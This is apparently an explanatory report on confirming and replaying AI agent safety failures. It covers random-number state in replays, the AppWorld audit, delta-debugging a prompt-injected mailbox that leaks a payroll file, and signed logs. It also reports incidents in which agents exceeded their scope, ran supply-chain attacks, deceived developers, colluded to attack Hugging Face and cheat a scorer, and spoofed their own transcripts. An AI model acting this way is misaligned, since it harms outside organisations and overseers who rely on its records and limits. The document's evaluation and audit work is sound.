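A snapshot that looks complete can still omit something that affects the replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated environment at 24 points, using a scripted agent instead of a language model. The simulation made some tool calls fail at random. The five copies restored from each snapshot had identical fingerprints and always behaved the same way as one another. But copies from 9 of the 24 snapshots differed from the original run when 5 per cent of calls failed, and copies from 20 of the snapshots differed when 20 per cent failed.

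The snapshots did not record the simulation's position in its sequence of random numbers. If the original run had already used seven numbers, its next call used the eighth, but the restored copies all shared a different starting position. The copies therefore agreed with each other, but their failures occurred at different calls from the original's. Once the researchers saved and restored the position, all 24 matched.

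The tester therefore has to compare restored copies with the original run as well as with each other. Checking only the final grade would have missed the problem, because the agent retried failed calls until they succeeded and so got the same grade in every case.

In another test, the researchers copied a saved database back into place, but the program silently kept using the old one, which was still open in memory. They noticed this only because they checked the restored contents.

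### The AppWorld audit

AppWorld is a simulated collection of apps, including a phone, email and a music service, that agents operate by writing Python code. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) took an archive of runs produced with a 2024 version of GPT-4o and examined all 71 in which the agent failed to complete its task. They reran the model's recorded code in fresh copies of AppWorld, so the tools ran live but the model was not called.

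Liu and Lu tried to reproduce each run twice in each of two setups, for a total of 284 attempts. The first setup reconstructed the settings declared in the archive, including the random seed. The second also reset the random number generator to that seed before every interaction. They counted a run as reproduced only if both attempts matched the original in everything the code printed, the changes to the app databases, and the grader's verdict, including its counts of passed and failed tests.

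| What had to match | Declared settings | Random numbers reset each time |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, databases and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Databases and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Resetting the random numbers let 26 more runs pass the strictest comparison. The difference falls to four runs if the printed output is ignored, and to zero if only the verdict is compared. One run did not finish within the time limit, so its final database and verdict are unknown in both settings.

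Most of the gap came from text about when login tokens expire. Under the declared settings, 25 runs printed a different expiry from the original, and the main test stopped at that first difference. When Liu and Lu let the recorded code continue, 24 of the 25 reached the original database changes and verdict, and the other was the run that never finished.

Ignoring text such as an expiry time would still be risky in a replay with a live model. Recorded code continues regardless of what the screen shows, but a model that reads a different time might log in again or choose another action.

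In the other four runs, the printed output and verdicts matched the original, but the databases did not. The differences included user records, messages and password-reset codes in the phone app. The grader may still have been right, because it checked only whether the agent had completed its task. But someone who compared only the printed output and the verdict would have accepted four replays that ended in a different state.

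### Differences that appear only later

A replay can pass all three of Liu and Lu's checks and still differ in a way that affects the next action. In one run that both settings had reproduced, the database rows were equal at the end. Liu and Lu then added the same request for a password-reset code to each copy. Both copies printed the same response but stored different data, because their random-number generators were at different positions. Setting the generators to the same seed before the request removed the difference.

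A second experiment on the same run showed a difference that matters for security, whereas two different reset codes may work equally well. The code had logged in 20 times. With the random numbers reset each time, every login produced the same token, as in the original log, but under the declared settings each login produced a different one. Liu and Lu added code that logged out with the latest token and then tried to change a playlist with the first.

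When the tokens were the same, logging out cancelled the first token too, and the app refused the change. When they were different, the first token stayed valid and the app accepted the change. AppWorld keeps its list of cancelled tokens in memory, so the database comparison could not cover it. If the safety property were that an agent must lose access after logging out, only the copy with different tokens would violate it. The result comes from one run that the researchers chose for closer study, so it doesn't show how often such differences occur.

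Saving the state before grading avoids false mismatches caused by the grader. In Liu and Lu's study, the grader changed which database the export code read, although the original data were intact. If they had exported the databases after grading, the number of admitted runs would have fallen from 42 to 35 under the declared settings and from 68 to 58 with the resets.

The audit covers one old version of AppWorld, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere. Liu and Lu also replayed 12 runs from another benchmark, BFCL, and found no differences in the data they checked.

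### Choosing what has to match

Khatchadourian's experiments show that when the model runs live, whether runs match can depend heavily on what is compared. He analysed 2,957 runs of agents on two synthetic financial tasks. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4 decided how to handle data errors in 50 cases, with three runs per case. It made the same decision in all three runs for 84 per cent of the cases, but called the same tools in the same order for only 26 per cent.

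In one case, which involved a negative trade price, all three runs recorded the decision "quarantine", but only one called the tool that refers a problem to a person. The software also recorded "quarantine" whenever it could not find a decision in the model's answer, so the matching labels may not reflect what the model wrote. In three cases on the other task, GPT-OSS 20B used the same sequence of tools in every run but did not always reach the same decision.

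Two runs can call the same tools in the same order even if only one of them contains a violation. For example, an agent might search files and then send an email in both runs, but send the payroll file to the accounts department in one and to an outsider in the other. Comparing the arguments of each call would distinguish the runs, and so would checking the messages on the local mail server.

For a witness, the comparison should cover everything that determines whether the safety property holds. In the payroll case, this means the recipient and the attachment, while the wording of the email can vary. For the logout property, it includes which tokens are still valid, even though neither the transcript nor the database records this.

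## From a confirmed witness to a claim about a deployed system

Suppose new runs confirm the payroll failure. Starting from the same saved mailbox, the office agent sends the file to an outside address in 7 of 20 runs, and each time the local mail server holds the message. The company still doesn't know which part of the mailbox causes the failure, whether a repair would remove it, or how often it would happen in use.

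### Reducing the witness

Delta debugging, which the computer scientist Andreas Zeller developed in the late 1990s, can shorten the mailbox in the same way that it can shorten a day of lift traffic. The tester removes part of the mailbox and, if the failure stops, puts that part back and tries removing another, using smaller parts as the search goes on.

In a simplified case, the mailbox holds eight messages and the failure occurs every time. The tester doesn't yet know that the agent sends the file only if it sees both message 3, which contains the hostile instruction, and message 6, which lists the outside address as belonging to the company's accountants.

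| Messages kept | File sent? | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | No | Try the other half |
| 5 to 8 | No | Neither half is enough, so remove two messages at a time |
| 3 to 8 | Yes | Discard 1 and 2 |
| 3, 4, 7, 8 | No | Put 5 and 6 back |
| 3 to 6 | Yes | Discard 7 and 8 |
| 4 to 6 | No | Put 3 back |
| 3, 5, 6 | Yes | Discard 4 |
| 3, 6 | Yes | Discard 5 |
| 3 | No | Put 6 back |
| 6 | No | Stop with 3 and 6 |

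Someone reading the full mailbox would probably have blamed message 3 alone. The reduced witness shows that the agent also needed a second message confirming that the address was legitimate. After each cut, the tester has to check that the agent still commits the same violation, because a shorter mailbox that makes it send out the holiday rota instead is a different finding.

The real agent fails in only about 35 per cent of runs, so one safe run after a cut is weak evidence that the cut removed the failure. If the failure rate is unchanged, the chance that seven runs will all be safe is 0.65⁷, or about 5 per cent. But a tester who accepts a cut after a single failure in seven runs may end up with a much weaker witness. Even if the cut has lowered the failure rate to 2 per cent, there is a 13 per cent chance that at least one of the seven runs will fail.

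A better rule is to make 20 runs at each cut and accept the cut only if at least four fail. This rule accepts a cut that leaves the failure rate at 35 per cent about 96 times in 100, and one that lowers it to 2 per cent less than once in 1,000. The ten tests in the table would then take 200 runs, though a sequential test could reduce that number. The final failure rate again has to come from new runs.

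### One cause, many witnesses

A long search may return 300 failing mailboxes. After reduction, 280 of them might consist of a hostile instruction and a message vouching for the address, which suggests a common cause. Testers can also group witnesses by the sequence of tool calls, or make a trial repair and see which witnesses stop failing. The trial repair gives the most direct evidence, but it can mislead if it is too broad. Switching off the email tool would stop all 300 failures, even if they had several causes.

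The number of witnesses says little about how often the agent fails in use. That rate is

failure rate in use = Σ (share of sessions with input x) × (failure rate of x)

where the sum runs over all inputs. A search measures the second factor for inputs it chose because they fail, and doesn't measure the first. If one session in a million contains any of the 300 mailboxes, and each fails in 35 per cent of runs, together they cause 0.35 failures per million sessions. A single witness that fails in only 1 per cent of runs causes 1,000 per million if one session in ten contains it.

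An attacker can change the first factor. Anyone who knows which two messages to send can make the mailbox appear as often as they like, so its rarity in past use offers no protection.

### Repairs that block only the witness

A regression test is a saved case that developers run after each change to check that an old fault hasn't returned. For the payroll failure, it would restore the two-message mailbox, run the agent a fixed number of times and check the mail server. If the repair is in the email tool's code, cut-point replay can test it without calling the model.

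A repair can pass this test and still leave most unsafe inputs unfixed. In the two-neuron network, the witness (0.9, 0.05) gives y = −0.05, although y should never fall below 0. A developer could add a rule that returns 0 whenever both inputs lie within 0.01 of those values. The witness would then pass, but the rule covers only 0.04 per cent of the square, while unsafe inputs fill 11 per cent of it. More than 99 per cent of the unsafe inputs would remain, including (0.92, 0.05), where y is −0.07.

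Language models and agents have the same problem, and nobody can measure the unsafe area. A filter might block the exact wording of message 3 but miss a paraphrase. KataGo's developer trained it on positions from a known attack, but it later lost to variants of that attack.

Before the repair, the tester should write variations of the witness with different wording, senders and files, and keep some from the developer. A new search against the repaired agent, with at least the budget of the first, is a harder test than these variations. The test set also needs legitimate tasks, such as sending the payroll file to a colleague in accounts, because an agent that never sends email would pass every safety case.

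A repair outside the model can cover many variations at once. For example, the email tool could refuse to attach any payroll file to a message to an outside address, whatever the prompt. The agent might still paste the salaries into the body of the message, so the variations should include that too.

### How outsiders can trust the record

Outsiders may suspect that the finder edited the transcript or used a different model. The simplest answer is to give them access to the same model version so they can measure the failure rate themselves. Without that access, they must rely on evidence about whether the record is accurate.

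A provider can sign its logs by having its server hash the model version, prompt, settings and answer, then sign the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can detect later changes to the record. But a provider could sign a false record, so the signature proves only that the provider vouched for it.

A hash commitment proves that a transcript existed by a given date. The finder publishes the transcript's hash on that date and reveals the transcript later. If the transcript is short or easy to guess, outsiders could recover it by hashing their guesses, so the finder should add a long random string to it before computing the hash.

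To check whether a logged answer came from the stated model, a reviewer needs the weights and a log that includes the random draws used in sampling. The reviewer runs the prompt and logged answer through the model to get the probabilities at every position, then works out which token each random draw should have selected. The model computes each position's probabilities from the logged text before it, so one mismatch doesn't spread to the rest of the answer as it can in a replay.

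Rounding will cause a few mismatches even in an accurate log, but only where the draw fell close to the boundary between two tokens. A mismatch far from any boundary suggests that someone changed the text, the settings or the model. Checking a log takes roughly as much arithmetic as generating the answer did, but it finishes sooner because the model can process all the tokens at once. Checking a random 1 per cent of a provider's logs would add about 1 per cent to the computing bill, plus the cost of storing the draws.

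Cryptographic proofs can in principle convince an outsider who has no access to the weights that a model produced a given output. But producing a proof for a large model takes far more computation than running the model, so this is impractical for an agent run of millions of tokens. Checking the model's output also can't establish that a tool result is genuine. For that, the source of the result, such as a mail server, would have to sign its own records.

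Providers also retire hosted models, and if nobody else has the weights, no one can then rerun the witnesses. The finder should therefore complete the repeated runs and save every answer before the retirement date. Running the prompt on the replacement model is worthwhile, but a safe result doesn't show that the old finding was wrong. Providers could avoid much of the problem by keeping retired weights and letting auditors run them on request.

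Some witnesses are too dangerous to publish, such as a prompt that reliably produces instructions for a weapon. As with a dangerous answer, the finder can publish a hash of the prompt and show the prompt itself only to a trusted reviewer. The reviewer runs it and reports the model version, the number of runs, the number of failures and the rule for judging them. Everyone else has to trust the reviewer, so a second, independent reviewer is worth the extra expense. Software companies have long received reports of security flaws in confidence, and in September 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a post on adapting that practice to AI safeguards.

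### Would it happen outside the test?

Even a fully documented failure may result from artificial test conditions. An impossible task, vague instructions or disabled safeguards can lead to behaviour that users would never see. Tests can also understate the risk, because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in use.

Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse, if it treats the targets as imaginary. This would matter less if models could reliably tell what was real. Anthropic reports four incidents in cybersecurity tests where the prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite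 being told not to* (2026).

Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to tell whether a model has recognised a test, so a transcript that never mentions one is weak evidence that the model did not notice it. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports OpenAI's tests of whether models can alter their reasoning on instruction. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra did so in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning at all.

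### AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks

In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. AISI tested whether Astra would attempt one without authorisation during a cybersecurity task. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that Petri, the auditing tool, used language models to simulate the whole scenario, so none of the actions affected a real system. AISI also switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, to measure what the model attempts without them.

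Astra completed a simulated attack in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent. GPT-5.5 completed none, but AISI ran it on a smaller set of tests. Help Net Security reports that Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

These results are good evidence that Astra will exceed its instructions in some situations, and that it did so more often than Sol in these scenarios. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, for example because it considered the action harmless. AISI considers these failures to follow instructions even if Astra suspected a simulation, which seems right because the instructions applied either way.

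The tests differ from ordinary use in several ways, so 29.2 per cent is not an estimate of how often Astra attacks anyone in ordinary use.

| Test condition | Why the rate in use may differ |
|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers off | With them on, fewer attacks should reach completion |
| Simulated tools and people | Astra may have noticed, which could push the rate either way, and a real developer might reject the malicious code |
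| Less explicit limits on scope | Attacks fell substantially, though not to zero, when AISI ruled out everything it had not listed |
| Automated replies to requests for permission | Astra often asked first, and the reply told it to use its best judgement, while a person might have refused |
| Scenarios that resemble earlier incidents | Few users ask for anything similar |

The rate also depends on the language model that played the other roles. A rerun with a more suspicious simulated developer could produce fewer completed attacks, even if Astra attempted them just as often.

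The figures also don't show that Astra is less safe than Sol overall. In tests of web browsing and office work, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also produced about half as many of the more serious warnings, according to Financial Express. These results and the earlier figures can both be correct because the tasks were different. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, so it would be valuable for an outside group to repeat its tests.

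AISI has also seen similar behaviour on the live internet. In July 2026, it ran seven models on two simulated networks, making 122 attempts. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some directed at real people and organisations, according to its technical paper as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. One attempt can include several such actions, so 19 out of 122 is not the share of attempts that went wrong. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 created a GitHub account and tried to win over the maintainer of an open-source project as part of a supply-chain attack. These efforts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

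These cases make it harder to dismiss the simulated attacks as role-play, but the test conditions were again unusual. The classifiers were off, and OpenAI notes that nobody had told the agents which uses of the internet were allowed.

Testing in a more realistic environment removes only some of the objections. AISI later built Zero Energy, a company network of virtual machines with working security software and no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run. Success meant recovering the administrator's password hash, which is much firmer evidence than a simulated tool's reply. But no security team was watching the network, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer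 machines. Safeguards were off here too, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the results do not reflect performance in public deployment.

### The Hugging Face attack as incident evidence

An incident record describes events that happened, so their realism is hardly in doubt. But investigators may be unable to reproduce them.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires agents to break into a program through a specified flaw. Agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI examining the attack and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit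 that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files were enough to establish that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, and to reconstruct the attack's main steps. One agent found working login details on the internet on 10 July. Early the next day, it discovered that a malicious dataset could make Hugging Face's server return unrelated data. Hundreds of agents then joined in, and by the afternoon one of them was running its own code on the company's servers. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

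To check how complete the record was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts they came from. They concluded that the record covered slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

The agents had also interfered with the record. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained tool calls in which the agent appeared to run one command but ran another. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows the output "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only small, obvious examples but could not rule out better-hidden ones. A recorder that an agent can alter is a poor source of witnesses, so the recording software should run where the agent cannot reach it.

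There was so much text that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits. They found that Sol made errors and often adopted the attackers' point of view. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of Sol.

The other 95 per cent or so were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident, so the investigators could not question it or run it again. A faithful rerun would also have required hundreds of agents, the shared software store through which they communicated, and Hugging Face's systems as they were that week.

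This leaves open what caused the cheating and how often it happens. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, and Wijk and colleagues think that these impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. Running the same model on only solvable tasks would test this, but they couldn't do that. Sol is still available and could be tested this way, but its results might not apply to the other model.

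The 700 attackers can't be used to estimate a failure rate either, because they read the same messages and gave each other assignments, so their decisions were not independent. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined. Those agents were already surrounded by others who were cheating, so the figure is weak evidence of how an agent working alone would behave.

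Outside readers have less evidence than the investigators did. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. METR has since asked that outside experts be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Such access could turn part of an incident record into replayable witnesses.

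### What one witness does to a safety case

A safety case, as AISI uses the term, sets out an organised argument that an AI system is safe in one particular setting, such as a given deployment. The company with the office agent might make either of two claims in its safety case:

1. The agent never sends the payroll file outside the company.
2. The agent sends it outside in at most one session in 10,000.

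One confirmed run on the deployed agent refutes the first claim if the claim covers that mailbox, however rare the mailbox is. Even a million safe sessions would not make the claim true. The company can repair the agent, exclude such mailboxes from the claim and enforce the exclusion, or fall back on the second claim.

The second claim may still be true. This witness has a failure rate of 35 per cent, so it refutes the claim by itself only if more than about one session in 3,500 contains such a mailbox. Suppose the company has also checked 30,000 sessions drawn at random from ordinary use and found no violations. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a sample of that size would contain no violations only about 5 per cent of the time, and the witness doesn't change that calculation. But the sample supports the claim only while future sessions resemble past ones, and an attacker who knows about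 the two messages can send them to every user.

The test setup matters as much as the wording. A witness found with the outgoing-mail filter off refutes a claim that the model never tries to send the file, but not a claim that the complete product never sends it, because the filter might have stopped the message. To defend the claim about the product, the company would have to show that the filter works on this witness and its variations, since it can no longer argue that the model would not try.
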